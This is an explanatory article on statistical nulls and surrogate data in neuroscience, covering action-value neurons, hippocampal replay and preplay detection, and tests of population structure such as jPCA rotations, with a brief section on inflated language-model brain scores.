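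One earlier study of action values used a more careful shuffle, which moved spike counts only within a block. This preserves each block's average firing rate, much as interval jitter preserves the number of spikes in each window. But it destroys slow drift within the block, which in the real data can still coincide with the animal's learning. Another study added the spike counts from previous trials to the regression to account for autocorrelation. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that both methods still misclassified random-walk neurons and unrelated recordings, because neither removed all the slow structure. Four other published methods failed in the same way.

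### Surrogates that keep the slow structure

Harris defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds consistently across repeats of the experiment. By this definition, a single session is closer to one observation than to several hundred. A valid surrogate should therefore replace or move a whole history at once and preserve its internal order.

Session permutation does this by pairing the neural data from one session with the behaviour from another. In Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's version, a neuron counts as an action-value neuron only if its activity is more strongly related to the values from its own session than to nearly all of those from other sessions. A neuron's drift is present in all of these comparisons, so drift alone doesn't tend to make the relationship with its own session stronger than the others. The test classified about 10% of the random-walk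 neurons as action-value neurons, as expected by chance, and 29% of the genuine action-value neurons.

They then applied session permutation to recordings of 214 neurons from the basal ganglia of rats, in which an earlier study had reported action values. At a significance threshold of 1%, the standard regression classified 32% of the neurons as action-value neurons, while session permutation classified only 3.6%. Two tests at that threshold would classify about 2% of neurons by chance. In the simulations, session permutation had missed only about a third of the genuine action-value neurons that the standard regression found, so a similar loss of power could not explain the drop.

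The method assumes that sessions are interchangeable. If recording quality and the animal's performance both decline from day to day, each session's neural data will match its own behaviour best even if the two are unrelated. Harris also asks for at least five sessions. With five, the neural and behavioural data can be paired in 120 ways.

Pseudosessions require only one real session, but the experimenter must have generated one of the variables at random. If a computer chose when the blocks changed, the same program can produce hundreds of alternative block sequences. The researcher keeps the neural data as they are and tests whether they predict the real sequence better than the alternatives. Because the experimenter controls the variable, this is the only method Harris compared that can show causation. The random rule must be known and must not depend on what the animal does. *Conditional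 Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) extends randomisation tests to experiments in which the stimuli depend on the animal's earlier actions.

A third approach is to shift one series in time relative to the other. A circular shift moves the end of the series to the beginning, so it keeps all the data and nearly all the autocorrelation. It assumes the series could equally well have started at any point in the cycle. A drifting signal rarely ends where it began, so the shift introduces a sudden jump where the ends meet. The jump makes the surrogates worse at predicting behaviour than the real data, and in Harris's simulations this produced many false positives.

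A linear shift avoids the jump by discarding some data. The researcher takes the middle of the behavioural series and compares it with stretches of neural data that start earlier or later. Harris used 19 shifts in each direction and required the association to be stronger at the true alignment than at any of the 38 shifted ones. This gave false positives in 2.7% to 2.9% of simulations and detected real relationships in 89% to 100%. The method assumes that one of the series is stationary across repeats of the experiment. That assumption fails if, for example, both series tend to decline over every session.

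### Three nulls in one study

The choice of null can depend on where a variable comes from. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), the International Brain Laboratory recorded from 139 mice in twelve laboratories as they turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. The team tested whether neural activity could predict three kinds of variable, using a different kind of surrogate for each.

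| Variable | Surrogate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Side on which the image appeared | Pseudosession, made with the task's own random rule | The rule ignores what the mouse does |
| Choice and reward | Synthetic session, in which a model fitted to the mouse's choices responds to a pseudosession | The model reproduces the slow patterns in the mouse's choices |
| Wheel speed and velocity | Imposter session, a run of consecutive trials taken from other sessions | Movements in other sessions vary over time in the same way |

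The assumptions become harder to check further down the table. The experimenters wrote the rule for the images, but they had to infer the model of the mouse's choices and had no adequate model of wheel movements. Imposter sessions also have a possible weakness, because the mice became slower and less accurate towards the end of a session, while the data for an imposter can start at any point in a session. If a neuron's firing also tends to change over every session, it might match the real movements better than the imposters for that reason alone.

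In their single-neuron analysis, Meshulam and colleagues shuffled the trial labels within blocks, which resembles the shuffle that failed for action values. This is less risky for the side of the image than for choices, because the task drew the side separately for each trial within a block, while choices depend on earlier choices.

### The reply, and what survived

Researchers who had reported action values in several of the earlier studies answered the criticism in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021). They reanalysed 383 sessions from 27 rats with four kinds of surrogate data. Two replaced the behaviour, using session permutation or pseudosessions from a fitted learning model. The other two replaced the neural data, using phase randomisation or its amplitude-adjusted version, AAFT. On simulated neurons that had nothing to do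 with the task, all four gave about the expected 5% false positives.

In the real recordings, pseudosessions and both phase methods found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area tested except the dorsolateral striatum. The other areas included two more parts of the striatum, several parts of the frontal cortex, and the hippocampus. Session permutation found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex, and the hippocampus. Signals for chosen value, the value of the action the rat had just taken, passed all four tests in every area.

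Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation was too strict for their data. The better option switched sides at every block change, and blocks always lasted about 40 trials, so the action values in one session often resembled those in another, or their mirror image. Surrogates from other sessions therefore contained part of the signal being tested for. Pseudosessions had the same problem because they copied the block structure. This is a fair reason not to treat a negative result as proof that action values are absent, and it may apply to the 3.6% in the earlier reanalysis if those sessions also resembled one another. However, the similarity should only reduce the test's power, so it gives no reason to doubt the results in the areas that passed.

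The results from phase randomisation are less secure than the 5% false-positive rate suggests. In the simulated neurons, each trial's underlying activity was 0.8 times the previous trial's plus noise. Its autocorrelation falls to about 0.1 after ten trials and 0.01 after twenty, so it hardly drifts over a 40-trial block. Even the standard test gave only a little over 10% false positives on these neurons, compared with the 23% to 43% that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found with real recordings. Shin and colleagues matched their simulation to real neurons' similarity from one trial to the next, but the dispute is about drift over tens of trials. Their simulated activity was also a stationary linear process, the case for which phase randomisation was designed. When Harris simulated neurons with step-like drifts, phase randomisation gave many more false positives than the linear shift did.

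The neurons that pass only the phase tests could therefore carry real signals that the stricter tests missed, or they could pass because of slow drift. The session permutation results are better evidence because permuting sessions leaves each neuron's drift intact. They support the claim that some activity in these areas is related to value beyond what drift can explain.

No correction for autocorrelation can show whether that activity represents action values specifically. A neuron might instead encode the policy, which is the probability of choosing one action over the other. This probability depends on the difference between the two action values, so a policy neuron's activity is related to both. But spike counts are noisy, and often only one of these relationships reaches significance. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated policy neurons in an animal that never computed action values,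 and the standard test classified 38% of them as action-value neurons.

One proposed test is to mix the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, then regress spike counts late in the session on the sum and the difference of those probabilities. A policy neuron's activity should correlate only with the difference, and that of a neuron encoding the overall value of the situation only with the sum, while an action-value neuron's activity should correlate with both. The test correctly classified 32% of simulated action-value neurons and misclassified only 5% of policy neurons. The regression has to use the probabilities the experimenter set, because the animal's estimated values change slowly even when the trials are mixed.

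Shin and colleagues also examined the sum and difference of the action values, and found that many neurons carried a mixture of signals. Depending on the area, 0% to 23% of the neurons related to an action value were related only to that value. In the ventral striatum and four frontal areas, the sum and difference were more strongly represented than the individual action values. They found similar mixtures in monkeys, in a task that randomised the values across trials and so removed the slow changes. Drift is therefore an unlikely explanation for the monkey results. However, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had objected that when cues announce the reward, as they did in this task, a neuron may encode the value of the cue rather than the action.

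Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, used session permutation and found a negative result. They recorded from mice whose better option switched sides every 125 to 175 trials. Just before the signal to choose, none of the six regions they analysed in detail, including the dorsomedial striatum, reliably reflected a running average of which side had been rewarded. This is weak evidence against action values elsewhere, because the average compares the two sides and so is closer to a policy than to the value of one action. The mice also relied over three times as much on their past choices as on past rewards, and only nine sessions included the dorsomedial striatum.

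### Language models scored against brain recordings

Slow structure can also inflate a language model's "brain score", which measures how well its activations predict the brain activity of people who read or hear the same text. Researchers fit a regression on part of the recording and test it on the rest, but this doesn't prevent the problem if neighbouring moments fall on both sides of the split. When Harris chose the test points at random, drifting neurons appeared to predict an unrelated variable in 100% of simulations. Even contiguous test blocks gave false positives in 54% or 92%, depending on the variable. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found the same problem in functional MRI recordings of people reading short passages. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random, so sentences from one passage appeared in both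 the training and the test data. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contained no information about language, only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were close to it. With random splits, it outperformed the language model GPT2-XL and accounted for 81.5% and 62.7% of the brain activity that GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments. Holding out whole passages almost reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, moving the middle layers from worst to best. Newer studies also add matched controls. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, compared eight language models with controls that included circularly shifted features and random features with the same autocorrelation. In two datasets of recordings from inside the skull, only 67 of 432 combinations of model, dataset, layer and score met the criterion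 for beating the controls.

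## Replay in the hippocampus: several shuffles, several answers

Researchers study replay while the animal is resting or asleep, so they cannot compare a neuron's firing with what the animal is doing at the time, as researchers looking for action values could.

The hippocampus is a brain region important for memory and navigation. Many of its neurons are place cells, which fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, the cell's place field. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in a particular order. When the rat later rests, the same cells sometimes repeat that sequence, forwards or in reverse, in 100 to 300 milliseconds. This is called replay, and it runs about 20 times faster than the original experience. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) reviews evidence that replay helps to stabilise memories and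 plan routes.

Replay has no ground truth, because the brain produces it spontaneously and nobody can independently check which route, if any, a resting brain is replaying. Researchers infer replay from the resemblance between activity at rest and activity during running. Some resemblance will always arise by chance, so the inference depends on which shuffle they use to define chance.

### From a burst of spikes to a p-value

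*Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* (Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues, 2024) compared common methods of detecting replay.

1. While the rat runs, measure each place cell's firing rate in every 10-centimetre stretch of track.
2. Find candidate events, which are brief periods when the rat is still and the recorded neurons together fire far more than usual. The event must also coincide with a ripple, a fast oscillation that tends to accompany replay.
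3. Divide the event into 20-millisecond bins and use the spikes in each bin to calculate how probable each position on the track is.
4. Compute the correlation between time and position, giving more weight to more probable positions. Steady movement along the track scores close to 1 or −1.
5. Shuffle the event 1,000 times and score each surrogate. The event counts as replay if it beats 95% of them.

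In step 3, the probability of position x is proportional to

f₁(x)^n₁ × f₂(x)^n₂ × ... × exp(−τ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + ...)),

where fᵢ(x) is the firing rate of neuron i at x, nᵢ is its number of spikes in the bin, and τ is the length of the bin. Suppose that cell A fires 20 times a second at the left end of the track and twice a second at the right end, while cell B does the opposite. If A fires once in a bin and B stays silent, the left end is 20/2 = 10 times as probable as the right. With only those two positions to choose from, the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.09. (The exponential term cancels because the two rates add up to 22 at both ends.)

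Place cells often fire in bursts. A burst that lasts 60 milliseconds can hold the decoded position in one place for three bins, so the decoded path may look smooth even when nothing is being replayed. Shuffles differ in whether they keep this smoothness.

| Shuffle | Procedure | Keeps | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike-train circular | Circularly shift each neuron's spikes in time by its own random amount | Each neuron's place field, spike count and most of its bursts | The timing of neurons relative to one another |
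| Place-field circular | Slide each place field along the track by its own random amount | All spikes and their timing | The positions of the fields relative to one another |
| Place-bin circular | After decoding, slide the probabilities in each time bin along the track by a separate random amount | The spikes, and how sharply each bin points to a position | The continuity of position from one bin to the next |
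| Time-bin permutation | After decoding, put the time bins in random order | The decoded probabilities in each bin | The order of the bins, including any smoothness due to bursts |
| Cell-identity randomisation | Reassign the spike trains among the neurons' place fields | Every spike train and the full set of place fields | The match between spike trains and fields |

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues warn that a shuffle is too easy to beat if it reassigns one neuron's spikes to several others, because this treats the spikes as independent. They suggest accepting only events that pass several kinds of shuffle. Takigawa and colleagues' first detector required an event to beat two shuffles, the place-field circular shuffle and the time-bin permutation.

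The choice of shuffle can reverse the direction of a result. In *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that during ripples in awake rats, the decoded position stayed still for more than 50 milliseconds in 52.8% of events, compared with 55.7% for time-bin surrogates, 43.9% for cell-identity surrogates and 44.4% for place-field surrogates. Stationary events were therefore slightly rarer than chance under the time-bin shuffle, but clearly more common than chance under the other two.

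### Spurious events per thousand

Takigawa and colleagues used recordings from five rats over ten sessions. In each session the rat rested, ran on two unfamiliar tracks, and rested again. To find out how often their detector was wrong, they made three versions of every candidate event with the cell identities randomised, then ran the whole detector, including its own two shuffles, on each version. Since the randomisation had destroyed any real replay, they treated every event that still passed as a false positive.

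| | Awake pauses on the tracks | Rest afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate at a threshold of 0.05 | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| Spurious events per 1,000 candidates, for each track | 75 | 87 |
| Threshold that brings the rate to about 5% | 0.032 | 0.028 |

A threshold of 0.05 should let through 50 spurious events per 1,000 on a single track. A candidate event can match either of two tracks, and across both, up to 150 per 1,000 would pass in awake rats and up to 174 in the rest afterwards.

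In the real awake recordings, about 400 of every 1,000 candidates passed. If r candidates were real and the detector caught them all, then r + 0.15 × (1,000 − r) = 400, which gives r ≈ 294 and leaves about 106 spurious events, or about a quarter of the detections. If the detector missed some real events, more of the candidates were real and fewer of the detections were spurious.

Part of the excess probably comes from non-independent samples, which also affected the action-value studies. One alternative detector correlates the order of the spikes with the order of the place fields. Its false-positive rate was about 5% when it used one spike per neuron and about 17% when it used every spike. Takigawa and colleagues also tested each half of an event separately, at half the threshold, which gave events extra chances to pass.

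The false-positive rate at the 0.05 threshold ranged from 2% to 18% across all the methods tested, so researchers can't infer that replay exists just because more than 5% of events pass that threshold.

Differences in false-positive rates also distort comparisons between methods. At a threshold of 0.05, a detector with one shuffle accepted about 50% of awake candidates, and a detector with two shuffles accepted 40%. After Takigawa and colleagues adjusted both to a false-positive rate of 5%, the first accepted 32% and the second 35%. The single-shuffle detector had seemed more sensitive only because it had a higher false-positive rate. Of the four shuffles used alone, time-bin permutation accepted the most events before the adjustment and the fewest after it.

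### Testing a detector on its own null

The estimated false-positive rate depends on how one randomises the data. Takigawa and colleagues made four kinds of randomised data and ran detectors with four different shuffles on each. When the randomisation and the detector's shuffle both acted on place, or both on time, the estimated rate was much too low.

One detector that used the place-field circular shuffle had, as expected, a false-positive rate of 5% on data randomised with that same shuffle. An event drawn from the place-field null is exchangeable with its surrogates, so it beats 95% of them about 5% of the time, however poorly that null represents a resting brain. The check can therefore reveal a mistake in the code but not a bad null. To learn how often a detector errs, a researcher needs data randomised in a way that the detector does not use.

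Cell-identity randomisation only partly meets this condition, and the peer reviewers of Takigawa and colleagues' paper at first unanimously opposed using it to estimate false positives. One pointed out that it resembles the place-field shuffle, since both break the link between spikes and places. It might therefore underestimate false positives for detectors that use that shuffle. The reviewer also noted that any randomisation may erase structure that produces false positives in real data. For example, excitable neurons might have several place fields and also fire more during candidate events.

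Takigawa and colleagues responded with further tests. Place fields taken from other sessions gave similar rates. For the detector with the place-field shuffle, shifting the spike trains gave a somewhat higher rate than randomising cell identities, which suggests a small bias of the kind the reviewer feared. The figures of 75 and 87 per 1,000 are therefore best read as minimums.

Another reviewer objected that a stricter threshold does not remove the causes of false positives, because each shuffle lets through different kinds of spurious event. Takigawa and colleagues agreed and recommend adjusting the threshold to compare detectors, not as a substitute for better shuffles.

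### A check that ignores order

The two tracks allowed a second check. For each event, Takigawa and colleagues summed the decoded probability on each track, ignoring the order of positions, and took the log of the ratio between the two sums. They used only neurons with fields on both tracks, since a neuron with a field on just one would automatically favour that track. They expressed the result in standard deviations, relative to surrogates made by randomly swapping each neuron's fields between the tracks.

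If the detector finds real replay, the events it assigns to track 1 by their order should also favour track 1 on this measure, and likewise for track 2. With adjusted thresholds, the average difference between the two groups was about 2 for awake events and about 1 for events during the rest period afterwards. In the cell-identity-randomised data, stricter thresholds still selected events with higher sequence scores, but the difference between the groups stayed near zero, because noise can produce a convincing sequence without also making the event favour the same track.

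The check revealed one group of doubtful events. In the rest period after running, about 20% of candidate events with weak ripples passed at the 0.05 threshold, twice the 10% one would naively expect by chance with two tracks. But the events that passed did not favour the track the detector had assigned them to, and only about 10% of the candidates passed after the threshold was adjusted.

Using two sequence detectors is a weaker check, because both give high scores to orderly firing and can be wrong in the same way. In *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats*, Forli, Fan and colleagues (2025) found 2,887 replays by spike order and 3,775 by decoding position. Both methods detected replay in both directions, but 71% of replays were forward with the first method and 57% with the second.

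### Replay shared between rats that never met

Recordings from different animals provide another kind of null, because their brains cannot have coordinated with each other. Trimper, Trettel and colleagues used this null in *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay* (2017) to test methods for studying grid cells, which are neurons in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex that fire at several regularly spaced locations. Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry had reported in 2016 that grid cells and place cells replay the same routes together. Trimper and colleagues applied methods modelled on that study's to place cells from five rats and grid cells from five others, pairing the events at random. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times, and every significant result was spurious.

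The main method measures how closely the positions decoded from the grid cells follow the route decoded from the place cells. Trimper and colleagues compared the result with three kinds of surrogate. They also selected the place-cell events in two ways, using either a spatial shuffle alone or spatial and temporal shuffles together.

| Surrogates for the comparison | Spurious results, events selected with spatial shuffle | Spurious results, temporal shuffle added |
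|---|---|---|
| Grid-cell events paired with other place-cell events | 56.9% | 8.2% |
| Grid-cell fields shifted along the track | 60.5% | 9.2% |
| Grid-cell spikes shifted in time | 0% | 0% |

The first selection was lenient. An event had to beat only 80% of its surrogates, and 1,347 of 1,386 candidates did. The stricter selection also changed other settings, such as how close to the route the decoded positions had to lie. But Trimper and colleagues had already tried narrowing that distance alone, and it made the results worse, so they credit the temporal shuffle with most of the improvement.

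The high rates against shifted fields probably arise because fields are laid out similarly across rats. Place cells favoured the ends of the track, and 21% of pairs made up of a place cell and a grid cell from different rats had significantly correlated maps. Shifting the fields destroys this resemblance, so unrelated recordings can score higher than the shifted surrogates.

The remedy did not work for a second method, which uses the replayed route to build a map of each grid cell's firing and compares it with the cell's usual map. Against surrogates with shifted spike times, the rate of spurious results fell only from 73.6% to 70.9%. Requiring at least five grid-cell spikes per event lowered it to 0.5% but raised the 8.2% in the table to 34.9%. All 1,000 repetitions reused the same ten rats, so the exact percentages may not hold for other recordings.

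### Preplay

Researchers have long disputed whether some sequences exist before the experience they represent, and this dispute is also partly about which shuffle to use. Dragoi and Tonegawa (2011) reported in *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies* that activity before a rat's first run on a new track can match the order in which its place cells later fire there. They called this preplay and proposed that the resting hippocampus organises neurons into sequences that help encode a later experience.

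Farooq and Dragoi (2024), in *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics of rodent hippocampal...*, recorded from ten young rats before their first run on a straight track. Five had grown up inside spheres, without straight edges or corners. Preplay exceeded chance in both groups but was less common in the sphere-reared rats. A simulation in *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* offers a possible mechanism. Preplay appeared in a network whose neurons formed random, modestly overlapping clusters. Shuffling cell identities across the whole network eliminated it, but shuffling them only within clusters left a weaker form, which suggests that cluster membership was enough to produce that weaker preplay.

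Takigawa and colleagues found no sign of preplay in the rest period before running. With adjusted thresholds, every method accepted close to 10% of candidate events across the two tracks, as expected by chance. The accepted events also did not favour the track the detector had assigned them to.

Wu and Wei's results may help reconcile the two sides. They measured how long the decoded position kept moving along the track during 6,749 ripples in four rats that had not yet run on it. The activity was more sequential than time-bin surrogates, but not significantly more so than surrogates with shuffled cell identities or shifted place fields. After the run, activity during ripples was more sequential than all three types of surrogate.

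The time-bin shuffle has the advantage that its surrogates contain the same decoded positions as the real event, so any difference between them must come from the order of those positions. But the shuffle also breaks up bursts, and Wu and Wei caution that this may make it too easy to beat. Beating it shows at most that the activity has some order in time. Preplay is the claim that this order matches a particular future track, and activity before the run failed to beat the two shuffles that break this match while keeping the timing of the spikes. Even against time-bin surrogates, the excess of sequences longer than 100 milliseconds was only 0.64% of events before the run, compared with 4.21% in the sleep that followed it.

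## Patterns in neural populations: matching means and covariances

Neuroscientists who record hundreds of neurons at once often search the neurons' joint activity for patterns that no single neuron shows, such as a combination of neurons that tracks an animal's decision. In *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017), Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham warned that such a pattern may follow from simpler properties of the data. Firing rates change smoothly over time, neurons are correlated, and a neuron often responds similarly under similar conditions, such as reaches to neighbouring targets. Data with these properties will contain some joint structure whether or not the population is organised in any special way.

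### A shuffle that destroys too much

The usual control shuffles the data across times, neurons or conditions. This breaks the pattern of interest, but it usually breaks one of the simpler properties too, so the researcher cannot tell which loss changed the result.

In an invented example, two neurons fire in five conditions at two time steps. The numbers are spikes above or below each neuron's average.

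| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 | Condition 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, both steps | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron B, both steps | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

A researcher claims that the population follows a dynamical rule, by which its state at step 1 determines its state at step 2. The test statistic is the share of step 2 activity that the best rule of the form "step 2 = m × step 1" explains:

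R² = (sum of products)² / (sum of squares at step 1 × sum of squares at step 2).

Each sum runs over both neurons and all conditions and comes to 24, so R² = 24²/(24 × 24) = 1.

The shuffle reorders the conditions at step 2 and keeps the two neurons together, so it preserves each neuron's values and the correlation between the neurons. Swapping conditions 1 and 2, for example, lowers the sum of products to 14 and R² to 0.34. Of the 120 possible orders, only the original gives an R² of 1, so the p-value is 1/120, or 0.008. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis.

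Now suppose the surrogates must also match the covariance between the two time steps. The squared differences between the steps add up to 24 + 24 − 2 × 24 = 0, so every matching surrogate has identical activity at both steps. Their R² is always 1, which makes p equal to 1, so smoothness is enough to explain the result.

The problem remains in real recordings, although they are less extreme. If the correlation between successive steps is 0.95 and the variance stays the same, predicting no change already explains 90% of the variance in activity at the next step.

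### Two ways to keep the covariances

Elsayed and Cunningham treat a recording as a three-dimensional array of times by neurons by conditions and compute a covariance matrix along each dimension. The time matrix, for example, measures how closely activity at one time resembles activity at another, summed over all neurons and conditions. The three matrices capture the smoothness of activity over time, the correlations between neurons and the similarity between conditions.

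Their first method, tensor maximum entropy, draws surrogates from the most random distribution whose means and three covariance matrices match the recording. (A tensor is an array with any number of dimensions, and entropy measures randomness.) That distribution is Gaussian. Its form is simplest after subtracting the means and describing the array along the principal axes of the three matrices, which are the directions in which the variation is uncorrelated. The entries zᵢⱼₖ are then independent, with a joint density proportional to

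exp(−½ × the sum over all i, j, k of (aᵢ + bⱼ + cₖ) zᵢⱼₖ²).

Each entry therefore has a variance of 1/(aᵢ + bⱼ + cₖ), where a belongs to the times, b to the neurons and c to the conditions. A computer solves for these numbers so that the variances add up to those of the recording along each axis. For example, the variances of all the entries with the same i must sum to the recording's variance along time axis i. To make a surrogate, the computer draws the entries at random, converts them back to times, neurons and conditions, and adds the means.

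These constraints leave much of the covariance structure undetermined. An array of 10 times, 20 neurons and 5 conditions has 1,000 entries, with 500,500 distinct variances and covariances among them, but the three matrices contain only 280 distinct numbers.

The other method, corrected Fisher randomisation, starts with an ordinary shuffle, such as shuffling the conditions separately for each neuron. An optimisation then adjusts the shuffled data until the covariances along all three dimensions are again close to the original ones, much as IAAFT corrects a shuffled single series. Each surrogate therefore has covariances close to the recording's, whereas maximum-entropy surrogates match them only on average.

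Maximum-entropy surrogates can also contain negative firing rates, because they are Gaussian. Real rates cannot fall below zero and are often skewed, so a rejection of the null might reflect the skew rather than the population structure. Phase randomisation has the same weakness when the measuring instrument has an uneven scale.

Other researchers have adopted the maximum-entropy method. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* tests a network model of the activity that follows the end of a sound. The model fitted the real responses significantly better than the surrogates, so correlations across times, neurons and sounds do not fully explain its success. Matching covariances is also useful outside neuroscience, for instance when choosing random directions to compare with a meaningful direction in a language model's activations.

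### Decisions in prefrontal cortex, rotations in motor cortex

Elsayed and Cunningham tested two published claims. One concerned the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that compared two vibrations separated by a delay. Individual neurons there respond to a mixture of the stimulus and the monkey's decision, but weighted sums of many neurons' activity can separate the two. The test statistic was the share of variance these sums captured, and it was about as high in the surrogates as in the recording. The separation is therefore expected from the means and covariances, and is not evidence of a further level of organisation. The information is still present, though, and another brain area could read it out.

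The other claim came from Mark Churchland and colleagues, who reported in 2012 that activity in the motor cortex rotates when a monkey reaches. They argued that preparation sets the starting state of a dynamical system, which then runs largely by itself and generates the muscle activity. The older, representational view is that each neuron's firing encodes some property of the movement, such as its velocity.

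They found the rotations with jPCA, a method that builds on principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the weighted sums of neurons' activity that capture the most variance.

1. Average each neuron's firing over the trials of each condition, then subtract its average across all conditions.
2. Use PCA to reduce the population to six components. Call these six numbers the state, X.
3. Fit the rule Ẋ = MX, in which the matrix M predicts the state's rate of change, Ẋ, from the state itself. Restrict M to pure rotations.
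4. Plot the planes in which the rotation is strongest.

In two dimensions, a pure rotation means that ẋ = −ωy and ẏ = ωx. The change is always at right angles to the state, so the state moves in a circle. The rule predicts the change rather than the next state, so activity that stays the same, as in the invented example, does not count in its favor.

Elsayed and Cunningham used the R² of a linear dynamical rule as their test statistic, and it was higher for the recording than for the surrogates. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, describe this as confirmation that the dynamical structure was not a by-product of simpler features. But they question what the rotations mean, partly because delays between neurons can produce them.

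### Waves from smooth noise and small delays

PCA can produce oscillations from data that contain none. Maxwell Shinn showed this in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) for signals that are smooth or shifted in time. Dyer and Kording explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) that slow waves describe any smooth signal efficiently, so PCA finds them whatever the source.

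A small calculation shows the effect. Take many short series of random numbers and replace each value with the average of itself and the next one. Neighbouring values now have a correlation of 0.5, and values further apart have none. For series of three averaged values, the principal components are:

| Component | Shape over time | Share of variance | Cycles of a wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50, 0.71, 0.50 | 57% | Half |
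| Second | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 33% | One |
| Third | 0.50, −0.71, 0.50 | 10% | One and a half |

Nothing in the data oscillates. The waves come from the covariance matrix, which depends only on how far apart two values are.

Delays have a similar effect, which *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* derives for neurons recorded in different sessions. Suppose that every neuron carries the same bump of activity, z(t), but at a slightly different time. For a small shift τ,

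z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t),

where z′ is the slope of the bump. PCA therefore finds two components, the bump and its slope, although the neurons carry only one signal. The slope is positive while the bump rises, zero at its peak and negative while it falls, so a plot of one component against the other traces a loop.

Climate researchers had encountered the problem of spurious oscillations earlier. In *Monte Carlo SSA*, Allen and Smith addressed it for singular spectrum analysis, which applies PCA to delayed copies of a time series. They compared the oscillations the method found in the data with those it found in filtered noise.

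### What the rotations in motor cortex show

Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, had already asked whether delays could explain the motor cortex result. They simulated 200 neurons tuned to the velocity of reaches in 13 directions. The neurons did not interact, but each responded with its own delay (standard deviation 72 milliseconds). jPCA found strong rotations in the simulated activity, whereas Churchland and colleagues had found only weak rotations in representational models without such delays.

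A plain shuffle of the conditions within each neuron destroyed these rotations, but it also destroyed the rotations in a simulation of the dynamical model. This shuffle could not distinguish the two explanations, so Michaels and colleagues developed a covariance-matched shuffle.

1. For each neuron separately, reassign its time courses to different conditions at random.
2. Exchange two conditions within a neuron. Keep the exchange only if it brings the covariances between neurons closer to those of the real data.
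3. Repeat, usually many thousands of times, until the covariances are 95% similar by their measure.

The values never change, and each time course stays intact. The test statistic was the R² of a pure rotation divided by the R² of an unrestricted linear rule.

| Data | Rotation ratio | p-value, covariance-matched shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons tuned to velocity, with delays | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Neurons also tuned to position, acceleration and jerk, with delays | 0.89 | 0.09 |
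| Dynamical model with two shared oscillators | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Artificial network trained to produce reaches | 0.74 | below 0.001 |
| Monkey motor cortex | 0.77 | below 0.001 |

The ratio alone would have been misleading, because it was higher in both simulations of tuned neurons than in the monkey. In the monkey data, unlike in the simulations, the rotation depended on which activity went with which condition across the whole population.

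A dynamical system with real rotations would fail the test if its oscillations started at the same phase in every condition. On subsets of the monkey data, the test generally needed more than 30 neurons and more than 8 conditions to reach significance, so a negative result from a smaller recording means little.

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic objection in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*. They reanalysed Churchland's recordings of 218 neurons in 108 conditions and found that the neurons peaked in roughly the same order in every condition. They then divided the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted the three average rates against one another, which produced curved loops. Shuffling the conditions separately for each neuron hardly changed the loops.

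Lebedev and colleagues then simulated neurons that fired one after another, with random strengths and no tuning to movement. jPCA returned noise at first, but it returned circles when they delayed the whole sequence in half of the conditions. It returned no circles when all the neurons peaked together. They concluded that jPCA is little more than a way to illustrate delays between neurons, and said that it would find rotations even in data combined from different monkeys.

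They also used ordinary regression to fit the real recordings to a figure of eight. The fit held for conditions they had left out, although nobody would propose a figure of eight as a mechanism of movement. A good fit to a chosen shape, even on new data, is therefore weak evidence that the shape matters.

Their shuffling result is less damaging than it looks, because it depends on whether jPCA subtracts the average across conditions. jPCA found no clear rotations in the shuffled recordings with the subtraction, which is the default, but did find them without it. Lebedev and colleagues consider the subtraction arbitrary and say it made the shuffled data unsuitable for jPCA. But the subtraction removes most of any firing order common to all conditions, and Churchland's claim was about differences between conditions. Lebedev and colleagues also recovered rotations from the shuffled data by delaying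 half of the conditions by 100 milliseconds. That delay was the same for every neuron, so it restored some of the coordinated differences between conditions that the shuffle had removed.

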